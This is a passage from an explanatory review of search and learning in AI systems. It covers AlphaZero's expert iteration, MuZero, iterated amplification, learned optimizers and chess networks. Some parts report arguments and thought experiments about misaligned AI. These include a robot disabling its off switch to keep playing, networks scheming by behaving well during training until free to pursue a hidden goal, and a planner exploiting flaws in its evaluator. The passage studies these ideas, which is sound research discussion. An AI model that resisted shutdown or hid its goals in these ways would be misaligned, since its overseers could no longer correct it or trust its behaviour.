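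The usual reply is that the argument describes what agents approach as they become more capable. Omohundro restricts his claims to "sufficiently powerful" systems and describes the rational agent as the limit of self-improvement. Bostrom expects an agent to be more likely to recognise instrumental reasons as it becomes more intelligent. On this view, unbounded search is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in physics, and real systems will resemble it more as they improve.

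The argument is persuasive if systems improve by searching more. They can also improve by knowing more, as Soar did when two hand-written rules removed most of its decisions, and better knowledge can lead a system to consider fewer strange plans. We also can't tell from an account of the limit how close to it a system has to be before the drives appear.

For some of the drives, though, the limit hardly matters. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, bases the case for self-protection on the observation that a robot can't play chess when it is turned off, and reports that a nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument. A planner with an operator for disabling its off switch, and a model in which being off prevents further games, could find a plan to disable the switch in about as many steps as STRIPS needed to fetch a box. A satisficing robot that only aimed to win its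 current game would have no reason to look for that plan until someone tried to turn it off.

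## AlphaZero and the training of networks to imitate search

A system can improve through more search or more knowledge. In 2017 two research groups independently built a training loop in which search and knowledge improve each other. They trained a neural network to predict a search program's choices, then used the network to guide the program's next searches. Soar's chunking also stored search results, but its rules carried over poorly to new problems, whereas a network can generalise to positions that no search has examined. The best-known system built this way is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat the leading programs of the time.

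### A fast apprentice and a slow expert

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the method expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones wins.

The apprentice is a policy network, a neural network that maps a position directly to a probability for each move. The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, which is far slower. It grows a tree of possible continuations by repeated simulation. In the traditional version, each simulation follows the tree down from the current position, adds a new position at the end, and plays random moves from there until somebody wins. The result updates a running average for every move on the path. Later simulations favour moves with good averages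 and give a bonus to moves that have had few tries. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Expert iteration repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a collection of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict these records.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

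Training a network to imitate search is a form of distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce in one pass the results of a slower process.

Anthony and colleagues began with a plain search of 10,000 simulations per move on a nine-by-nine board. One network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned what share of the simulations each move received. Both failed to predict the chosen move in about 47 per cent of positions, but the network that learned the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The shares show which moves are nearly as good as the best, so training penalises a harmless mistake less than a serious one. After more training, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, without searching itself.

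The network was even more useful for guiding search. A search that used it won 97 per cent of games against the plain search, although each simulation took twice as long. Doubling the plain search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56 per cent. Later apprentices in the loop comfortably outplayed earlier experts.

The final program played MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion that used a hand-made theorem prover to discard bad moves. It won 75.3 per cent of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran ten times as many. This is impressive for a program that started with only the rules, but it doesn't show that the program was the best Hex player. The newer MoHex 2.0, which was unavailable for testing, was about 250 points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

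### One move by AlphaGo Zero

The other group, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used about 100,000 times as much computing power for training. Its game was Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Previous versions had first trained on thousands of human games, while the new one, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play (DeepMind, 2017).

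Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs. One is a probability for each move. The other is a value, v, between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win. The value replaces the random playouts of the traditional search. To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, each with three stages:

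1. From the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each step until the path reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network on that position to get v and a probability for each next move.
3. Go back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including v in its average.

The score of move a in position s is

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

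Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, or 0 if it has reached none. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move. N(s,a) counts the simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c determines how much the search explores. At first the network's probabilities largely decide which moves the search tries, but as the visits add up, the averages matter more. When it is the opponent's turn, the search uses values from the opponent's side, so it evaluates each move against strong replies.

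In an invented example with three moves, the network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. The first simulation of A returns a value of 0.2, but the second reaches a good reply for the opponent and returns −0.4. Every position reached through B has a value of 0.4.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 |
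| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | B | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.24 | B | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | B | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B | 0.4 |

All scores start at zero, and in this example the tie goes to the most probable move. After two simulations, A has an average of −0.1 and B's score overtakes A's. B's lead then shrinks because A's bonus grows while A is not being chosen, and an eleventh simulation would return to A.

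The final visit counts are 2 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, so B is the program's strongest choice. The counts also determine the network's new training target, π. Each move's share of π is proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where N(s,a) is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ at 1, the target is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, in place of the network's original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature near zero would put nearly all of the probability on B.

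### From visit counts to a better network

AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself this way. For each position it stores the target π and the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, a sum over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's target π. In the third, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is a small weight. This term penalises large values in θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

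If the network gave the position in the example a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term is 1.07 before training and would fall to 0.50 if the network reproduced the target exactly. The improved network guides the searches in the next round of games, and those searches produce new targets.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better, but the player based on it lost to the self-taught one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and eventually favored variations that human players had not known, but it was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners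 learn early.

AlphaZero applied the method to three games with almost no changes. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game, using 800 simulations per move. They dropped AlphaGo Zero's step of testing each new network against the best previous one. In a hundred games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

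AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. A traditional chess program assumes the best play by both sides, so a single badly misjudged position can determine its choice. AlphaZero averages the values of many positions, which Silver and colleagues suggest tends to cancel out the network's errors. The comparison supports Newell and Simon's view that the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence, although the network had learned from an enormous amount of search during training.

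### The network without the search

DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days and rated it with and without search. The network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, it reached 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

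The network was still a strong player on its own. Using a single pass per move, it was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 with a search running on 176 graphics processors. But after 40 days of distillation, it was still far weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search. One reason is that whenever the network improves, the search it guides improves too, so the network is always being trained to imitate a stronger player. The rated version of AlphaGo Zero also had five seconds per move, more than ten times as long as the searches the network had learned to imitate.

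Chess programs built on the same method still play much better with search than without it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It was rated 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 without search. These ratings come from matches against Stockfish and aren't comparable with DeepMind's Go ratings.

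Some of the gap between play with and without search may come from the training method. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero's predictions with the true value of every position in a small game. AlphaZero played perfectly with search and considerably worse without it. An alternative training method also produced perfect play with search, but its network was much stronger alone. The proposed explanation is that search makes up for a mediocre policy, so AlphaZero's network never has to learn a good general one. The drop in strength without search therefore doesn't measure how much a network could learn.

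### Search in a learned model

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could predict the result of any move because their programmers had supplied the rules. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned its own model. It has three parts:

- A representation function turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
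- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero's tree search runs entirely on hidden states. Training compares predictions up to five steps ahead with the rewards that followed, the moves that later searches favoured, and the eventual results. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a real position, so it can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions. Hidden states are much harder for a person to read than a STRIPS program's description of what will be true after each action.

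MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model still performed well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training.

Longer searches kept making MuZero stronger in Go, but in Atari games they helped only slightly, with no further gain after about 100 simulations, and the network played well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. They also suggested that errors in the learned model might limit the gains from more search, which would also make performance level off.

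### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can substitute for search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes, then tested the networks for the nine-by-nine board with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions. For a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed at run time by a factor of about fifteen. A network that needed a tree of 450 positions would need one of 30 after ten times as much training, and one of 2 after a hundred times as much. The trade-off continued until the tree contained a single position, at which point the network was playing without search.

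A program is trained once but searches at every move. At Jones's rate, ten times as much training reduces total computation if the searches over the program's lifetime would otherwise use more than about ten times the computation of the original training. Jones had thought of run-time computation as much "cheaper" than training computation, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones concluded that the key difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

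Jones measured this rate in one small game, Hex, and it is likely to differ elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero's strength at Connect Four and Pentago grew more slowly with training compute than in Jones's data. Researchers are also still making training more efficient. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) belongs to a line of work that starts practice games from selected positions instead of always from an empty board.

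The idea has spread to other kinds of games and to discussions of language models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that researchers have used both training and run-time computing to improve play in games with hidden information, including Diplomacy, where players negotiate in ordinary language. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) cites the trade-off between training and run-time computing in Hex to explain why language models might also benefit from more computing at run time.

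### The five questions with and without the search

| | With tree search | Network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates at run time | Yes | No explicit comparison of continuations |
| Separate goal or test | Partly | No |
| Predictive model | Yes, from the rules or learned | Predicts the winner, but has no built-in way to simulate moves |
| Range of candidates | Legal moves in one game | Legal moves in one game |
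| New goal without retraining | Only to a limited extent | No |

Whether a network can look ahead internally, with no separate search program, is a question that researchers have since studied in chess networks.

AlphaZero's goal is only partly separate from what its network has learned. The rules score finished games, but most simulations stop long before the end and rely on the network's value, which combines the goal with what the network has learned about reaching it. Suppose a user wanted AlphaZero to lose. Reversing the sign of every value would direct the search towards losing positions, but the move probabilities would still favour winning moves, and each value would still be based on both players trying to win from then on. In A*, by contrast, the user only has to replace the target pattern.

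AlphaZero resembles the machines in the thought experiments more closely than any of the classical programs did, because it finds strategies its makers don't know and uses good knowledge to guide its search. But it searches only over legal moves in a board game, which don't include actions such as acquiring a computer.

The rules of Go also define what counts as winning, and winning is the whole aim of the game, so a bizarre move that wins does no harm. In Wiener's war game, by contrast, the points were a poor substitute for what the country wanted. AlphaZero's success is therefore good evidence that search and learning can produce superhuman plans, but it gives no reason to think such plans would be safe where people can't write down everything they care about.

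### Iterated amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that nobody knows how to write a reward function that faithfully represents what people care about. He thought AlphaGo Zero's training loop might help by offering another way to train a powerful system. The loop repeatedly applies a procedure that improves on the network's choices, then trains the network to imitate the improved choices. If some such procedure made a system more capable while preserving its good intentions, many rounds could produce a system that was both powerful and aligned.

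For this role, Christiano proposed letting the system think for longer, for instance by dividing a question into parts and answering each separately. He did not propose tree search, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment".

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, developed this into a method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question that is too difficult to answer alone into easier questions and gives these to copies of a model. The person combines the answers, and the model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, copies of the improved model help the person answer harder questions.

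Iterated amplification differs from expert iteration in Hex and Go in having no external measure of success. The standard for a good answer comes only from how the person divides questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X, the model being trained, would learn the goal together with the skill, instead of maximising a measure that someone had specified in advance.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" describes tests of the training process on five artificial tasks. In one, each of 64 numbers points to another, and the model has to say where a chain of up to 64 steps leads. This question is easy to divide because a 64-step chain is two 32-step chains in a row. A short program took the place of the human. The models learned all five tasks almost as well as models trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. They needed tens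 of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, but they used about twice as much computing per training question.

The experiments show that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide up important real questions. The tasks also involved no human values, so the experiments could not test whether the loop preserves them.

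### Faults that pass into the network

A network trained to imitate a search can also learn the search's mistakes. In the worked example, the search never tried move C. If C were the winning move, the target would still train the network to give it a probability of zero, making later searches even less likely to try it. AlphaGo Zero guards against this by adding random noise to the probabilities for the first move of each search, so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves.

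Two studies describe related weaknesses. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that the search improves on the network only if the value estimates are accurate enough. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) points out that changing the move-selection formula also changes the visit counts, and so what the network learns, even though the best move is the same. It proposes calculating the training target from the estimated values, which makes the target less sensitive to the formula.

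In games, training can correct the network's errors because it compares the network's value estimates with the game's final result, which the rules determine. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that iterated amplification has no equivalent signal, and someone who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded". If H and the copies of X share a mistaken belief, their combined answer may contain it, and the next version of X will learn it as correct. Dividing the work can also cause a problem, because copies that each see only a small part of a task may not notice that the parts add up to something harmful.

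Distillation may also introduce faults that the original process lacked. Another commenter thought that making this step safe was the hardest part of the proposal. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve a task in a completely different way from the person who divided it up. A person could check each question and answer in the original process, but the model that replaces it produces only the final answer. Its method may give the same results as the original process in training but different results elsewhere.

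*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that adds oversight, in which the person and the current model together inspect the model as it trains. Together they can do more than the model can alone, but because the model helps with the inspection, a fault in the model could also affect the inspection.

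## The 2019 definition of a learned optimizer

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a network trained to replace a slower process may reach its answers by a different method. A year later, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered the possibility that this method is itself a search for options that score well on a goal no programmer chose. The thought experiments assume that their machines search, whereas Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a machine that does.

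### An internal search with an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search through alternatives. The optimizer was the cap's designer, who considered various designs and chose that one.

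Gradient descent is an optimizer too, because it searches for a good network. The finished network may do no searching, like the bottle cap, or it may run a search of its own. If it does search, it is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the one used to train it. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to red things then earns as much reward as one that searches for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and other objects in red, the first network would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

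In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that the paper's definition is deliberately mechanistic. By contrast, under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", an observer attributes goals to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky's measure in bits also depends only on results. By the 2019 definition, A* is an optimizer and the lookup table for the eight-puzzle is not, although both solve the puzzle.

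The definition closely resembles Newell and Simon's account of problem solving as a generator plus a test:

| | Newell and Simon, 1976 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | A generator of symbol structures | A search through outputs, plans or strategies |
| Judgement | A test that candidates pass or fail | A function that scores candidates |
| Stopping point | A candidate that passes | Unspecified |
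| Form of the goal | Symbols | Any explicit representation |
| Origin of the goal | Whoever states the problem | Training, in a learned optimizer |
| Role of knowledge | Essential, because computing is scarce | Not part of the definition |
| Which systems search | All symbol systems that solve problems | Some trained networks, perhaps |

A pass/fail test is a scoring function with only two scores, so the Logic Theorist and STRIPS both qualify as optimizers. The important difference is that the user of STRIPS typed the goal in, whereas nobody writes a learned optimizer's goal or knows where in the network to look for it. The definition also depends on what counts as search, which is disputed, as NicholasKees and janus observe.

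Under this definition, the answer to the first two of the five questions is yes, because a learned optimizer compares candidates at run time and has a distinct objective. The definition doesn't require a model that predicts outcomes, although a network that plans would need one. It also doesn't limit the range of candidates, but Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives and searches that extend to the real world. Whether anyone could give a learned optimizer a new goal depends on whether they could find its existing one.

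### Why training might produce a search

One argument is that search can compress a long list of answers into a short program. A program that searches for a route through a long maze can be shorter than a list of every turn, and it works on any maze. If each turn takes one bit to record and the search program takes 2,000 bits, the program is shorter for any route of more than 2,000 turns. Training tends toward simple solutions, so it might produce a general maze-solver even if it only ever used one maze. Similarly, tree search in chess and Go is a single strategy that works for an enormous number of positions.

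The other argument is about variety. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, on Yudkowsky's measure, and the network has to handle N situations that each need a completely different response. Building a search that contributes x bits in any situation costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build, a network can have at most 50 bits of search. If it faces ten situations, it does better without search, because training can put 100 bits into each response. If it faces a hundred, it does better with search, which can still supply 50 bits for each response, while training alone can supply only 10.

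Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that no two situations have anything in common. In chess, for example, the habit of taking undefended pieces helps in many positions, and training has to build it only once.

The paper also lists reasons why a search might not appear. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it may never produce a search if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance. Developers of most networks use far more computation to train them than to run them, which favours working out good heuristics in advance. A penalty on running time would have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and described the conditions that produce them as very poorly understood.

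### Search on a fixed budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov raises an objection based on running time. He suggests that people expect networks to contain searches because human programmers like short programs. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so a short program is often cheaper overall even if it wastes computation. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of a program's simplicity, counts only its length and ignores its running time.

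Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which is probably the shortest program for sorting a list. It shuffles the list, checks whether the items are in order, and shuffles again if they aren't. It consists of a generator and a test, with no knowledge to guide them. Sorting ten items this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, whereas a program that inserts each item into its place among those already sorted needs at most 45 comparisons.

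A network's designers fix the amount of computation before training begins. Vendrov imagines 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the best approximate solution within those limits. A search has to use some of the computation on candidates that it then rejects, and a set of direct heuristics might use the same computation better.

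A toy puzzle with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Every turn offers three moves, and only one is right. A program has 50 steps to choose a move, and in each step it can either generate and test one position or apply one rule. The solution is within three moves in 10 per cent of positions, exactly four moves away in another 10 per cent, and further away in the rest. A program that finds no answer guesses.

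- A blind search can examine all 39 positions up to three moves ahead, but not the 120 up to four moves ahead. It solves 10 per cent of positions and guesses right in a third of the others, which makes 40 per cent.
- Fifty direct rules each give the right move in a different 1.6 per cent of familiar positions. Together they cover 80 per cent, and lucky guesses raise the total to 87.
- A mixed program has one general rule that always discards a wrong move. With two moves left at each turn, it can look four moves ahead in 45 steps. It solves 20 per cent of positions and guesses right in half of the others, which makes 60 per cent.

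| Right moves | Familiar positions | Positions that no direct rule covers | A puzzle with few patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Direct rules | 87% | 33% | 40% |
| General rule and search | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last column, each direct rule covers only 0.2 per cent of positions. Training that rewards performance on familiar positions would select the direct rules, as Vendrov expects. They do worse than search when the puzzle has few patterns to exploit. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks like this, such as randomised mazes, where a search may well emerge.

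Vendrov also limits the conclusion to systems that search. A thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without searching through alternatives. Gradient descent might produce much more elaborate controllers that work this way, and these could still pursue goals.

The objection weakens the comparison with human evolution, which the 2019 paper uses as an illustration. Evolution has to specify a brain through a limited amount of DNA, which strongly favours compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets each of a network's parameters directly. Hubinger and colleagues had noted this difference themselves.

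Vendrov concludes that an agent produced entirely by training might be safer than a program that an AI writes on request, because the written program would reflect human programmers' preference for explicit search with a simple objective.

### Replies to Vendrov

The commenter tailcalled asked why a network had to contain either pure search or none, and expected it to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum, but thought that if a network took only a few steps of search from a very good starting point, the search would contribute little to its success. Vendrov concedes a good deal here, because even a short search can find an option that the heuristics alone would have missed, as the mixed program does.

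John Wentworth objected that generating and checking actions one by one is only brute force, while human problem solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. On this view, the ability to solve problems in general is what matters for the 2019 argument.

Wentworth gave two further reasons to expect this ability in networks. First, some heuristics are general. The planning heuristic FF, for example, gives useful estimates in almost any planning problem. Second, problem solving is recursive. A network that breaks a problem into parts can use the same machinery on each part, so it has to learn that machinery only once.

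Vendrov and Wentworth partly meant different things by "search". Vendrov thinks a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so he regards a person who considers a few dozen possibilities as not searching much. Wentworth considers that person a prime example of search. A network that solves a wide range of problems while comparing very few options could therefore confirm both views.

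The 2019 definition refers to searching through a space, which favours Vendrov's reading. The concern about misplaced goals fits Wentworth's reading just as well, since a general problem solver with the wrong goal is dangerous however few plans it compares. But a fixed computation budget is also a reason to doubt that a network is a general problem solver. Wentworth later doubted that general-purpose search would be a compact solution in current network designs, and expected most of the danger to come from future ones.

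### Guessing a network's goal from simplicity or numbers

If a network does search, the next problem is to predict what it searches for. Hubinger and colleagues expected that several wrong objectives would usually be simpler than the right one and would fit the training data equally well. Their most worrying case, which Joe Carlsmith calls scheming, is a network that understands its training and behaves well only until it is free to pursue another goal. Almost any long-term goal could make a network a schemer, because it would give the network a reason to behave well for now. There seem to be far more possible schemers than honest networks, so training might be more likely to find a schemer.

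In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith is cautious about such arguments and describes discussions of simplicity as "often problematically vague" about what simplicity means. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its hidden goal and what good behaviour would be. However simple the goal, that reasoning uses part of a fixed computing budget.

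Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply it to a network that learned addition from 992 four-digit sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992, and almost none of them can add any other numbers. If the counting argument were sound, the network should have failed on new sums, but it generalised. Networks that generalise badly are not hard to reach, either. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent on new data.

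The example shows that the number of possibilities means little without their probabilities. Commenters who defended the argument after September 2025 accepted this and proposed weighting each goal by its simplicity. One called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a short description leaves the remaining bits free to vary, so many networks fit it. Another asked what counting still adds once simplicity supplies the weights. The commenters also distinguished a preference for short programs from a preference for fast ones, and agreed that a preference for fast programs puts deception at a disadvantage. Hubinger and Vendrov had disagreed about the same issue, but for methods instead of goals.

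One commenter cited CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A network trained to collect the coin learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training games corrected this, although countless stranger goals would still have fitted the data. The result is evidence that training favours simple goals, and in this case the intended goal was simple. Defenders of the counting argument reply that a small game-playing network can't scheme, and that a capable schemer would pass every such test.

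Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network would keep its goal separate from its means of reaching it. A fully replaceable goal requires the network to retain knowledge that is useless for its present task but might serve some other goal, and specialising is more efficient. They argue that even an explicit objective need not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans and a second network selects the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. A longer search would turn up plans that exploit flaws in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating, rather than lead the planner to blackmail the hospital. This is a good argument against scheming, but not against harm, since a patient who needs surgery still wouldn't get it.

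Cohen and Hutter raise a different objection in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider a network trained to imitate people, in which one part computes what a person would do and a hidden agent approves the result while it waits for a chance to act. During training the agent only has to approve, and "a rock could do that". Gradient descent should therefore turn the agent into something more useful or replace it with a constant. They don't regard the argument as conclusive, and it applies only to imitation. The 2019 paper concentrates on networks trained by reward, where no part has to compute what a person would do.

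### Observations that could decide between the two views

Both sides expect search in randomised mazes, so finding it there would do little to decide between them. A task with many regularities is a better test, because the compression argument still predicts search while Vendrov's predicts direct heuristics. Experimenters could also reuse the same layers several times, which lets them change how much a network stores without changing how much it computes. If a network starts to search when it has less room for stored rules, compression is probably the cause, but if it searches only when it has more steps available, the amount of computation matters more.

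Behaviour gives weaker evidence about whether a system is searching. A system that searches should have more trouble when the solution is more steps away, and should improve when given more time. One that relies on direct heuristics should fail on unfamiliar positions even when the solution is near. A system that mixes the two would show some of each pattern.

More direct evidence has to come from inside the network. If the network compares options, researchers should be able to find its representation of a move it considers and rejects, alter that representation, and change the decision. A second test is to replace the network's objective. If the network then pursued the new goal just as competently, it would have the separate goal that Belrose and Pope doubt. Researchers have begun running the first kind of test on networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

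## Chess networks that play without a search procedure

AlphaZero's network could choose moves without its tree search, but it played much worse. By 2024, other networks played chess at about the level of a human master with little or no external search. If training does produce search procedures inside networks, these chess networks are a good place to look for one.

### A network trained on Stockfish's scores

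In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran the chess engine Stockfish for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion scores, each an estimate of the player's chance of winning. Running the evaluations one after another would take about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the scores.

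A short program plays by running the network once for each legal move and picking the move with the highest predicted score. This is still a search in a narrow sense, but it compares only about thirty moves and looks one move ahead. Any knowledge of how the game might continue after that has to come from the network.

The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz games, which last a few minutes. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

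Ruoss and colleagues describe the blitz rating as grandmaster level, which is probably too generous. The same network was rated 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the term "master", because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls.

The paper's title refers to amortization, which means spreading a cost over many uses. Stockfish does the computationally heavy searching once, before training, and the network draws on the results for every later move. This is distillation again, but from another program's search. The network did not fully match Stockfish, which had a rating of 2,711 in the same tournament when it used the time limit that produced the training data. Distillation also doesn't explain how the network arrives at its scores.

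Some of the weaknesses that Ruoss and colleagues report arise because the network evaluates each position afresh. It receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also fail to finish a won game. The training data scored every forced checkmate at 100 per cent, however long it took, so training didn't favour a mate in three moves over a mate in five, and the network could keep switching between winning plans. To fix this in the Lichess games, Stockfish used its search to choose among the five best moves when they all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed with that assessment.

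Newer networks need less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. It produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass. It has a rating of 2,374 and uses less than a fiftieth as much computation per move as the 270-million-parameter network. Because no outside program compares the moves, any comparison has to happen inside this kind of network.

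### A rook move that has not happened yet

Three claims about such a network are easy to confuse: that it represents future moves internally, that it uses them to choose its present move, and that it does this for several lines of play and compares the results, which would be search in the narrow sense. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the first two in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used an earlier Leela network, which had learned by imitating the engine's searches, as in expert iteration.

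The network has 15 layers. After each one it holds a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can examine what it stores about a particular square at a particular stage. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a much smaller one did not, since rules of thumb were less likely to be enough for these. One of them goes as follows:

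```
1st move   White   knight to g6
2nd move   Black   pawn takes the knight (the only reply)
3rd move   White   rook from d4 to h4, checkmate
```

The first move gives away a knight, and it makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

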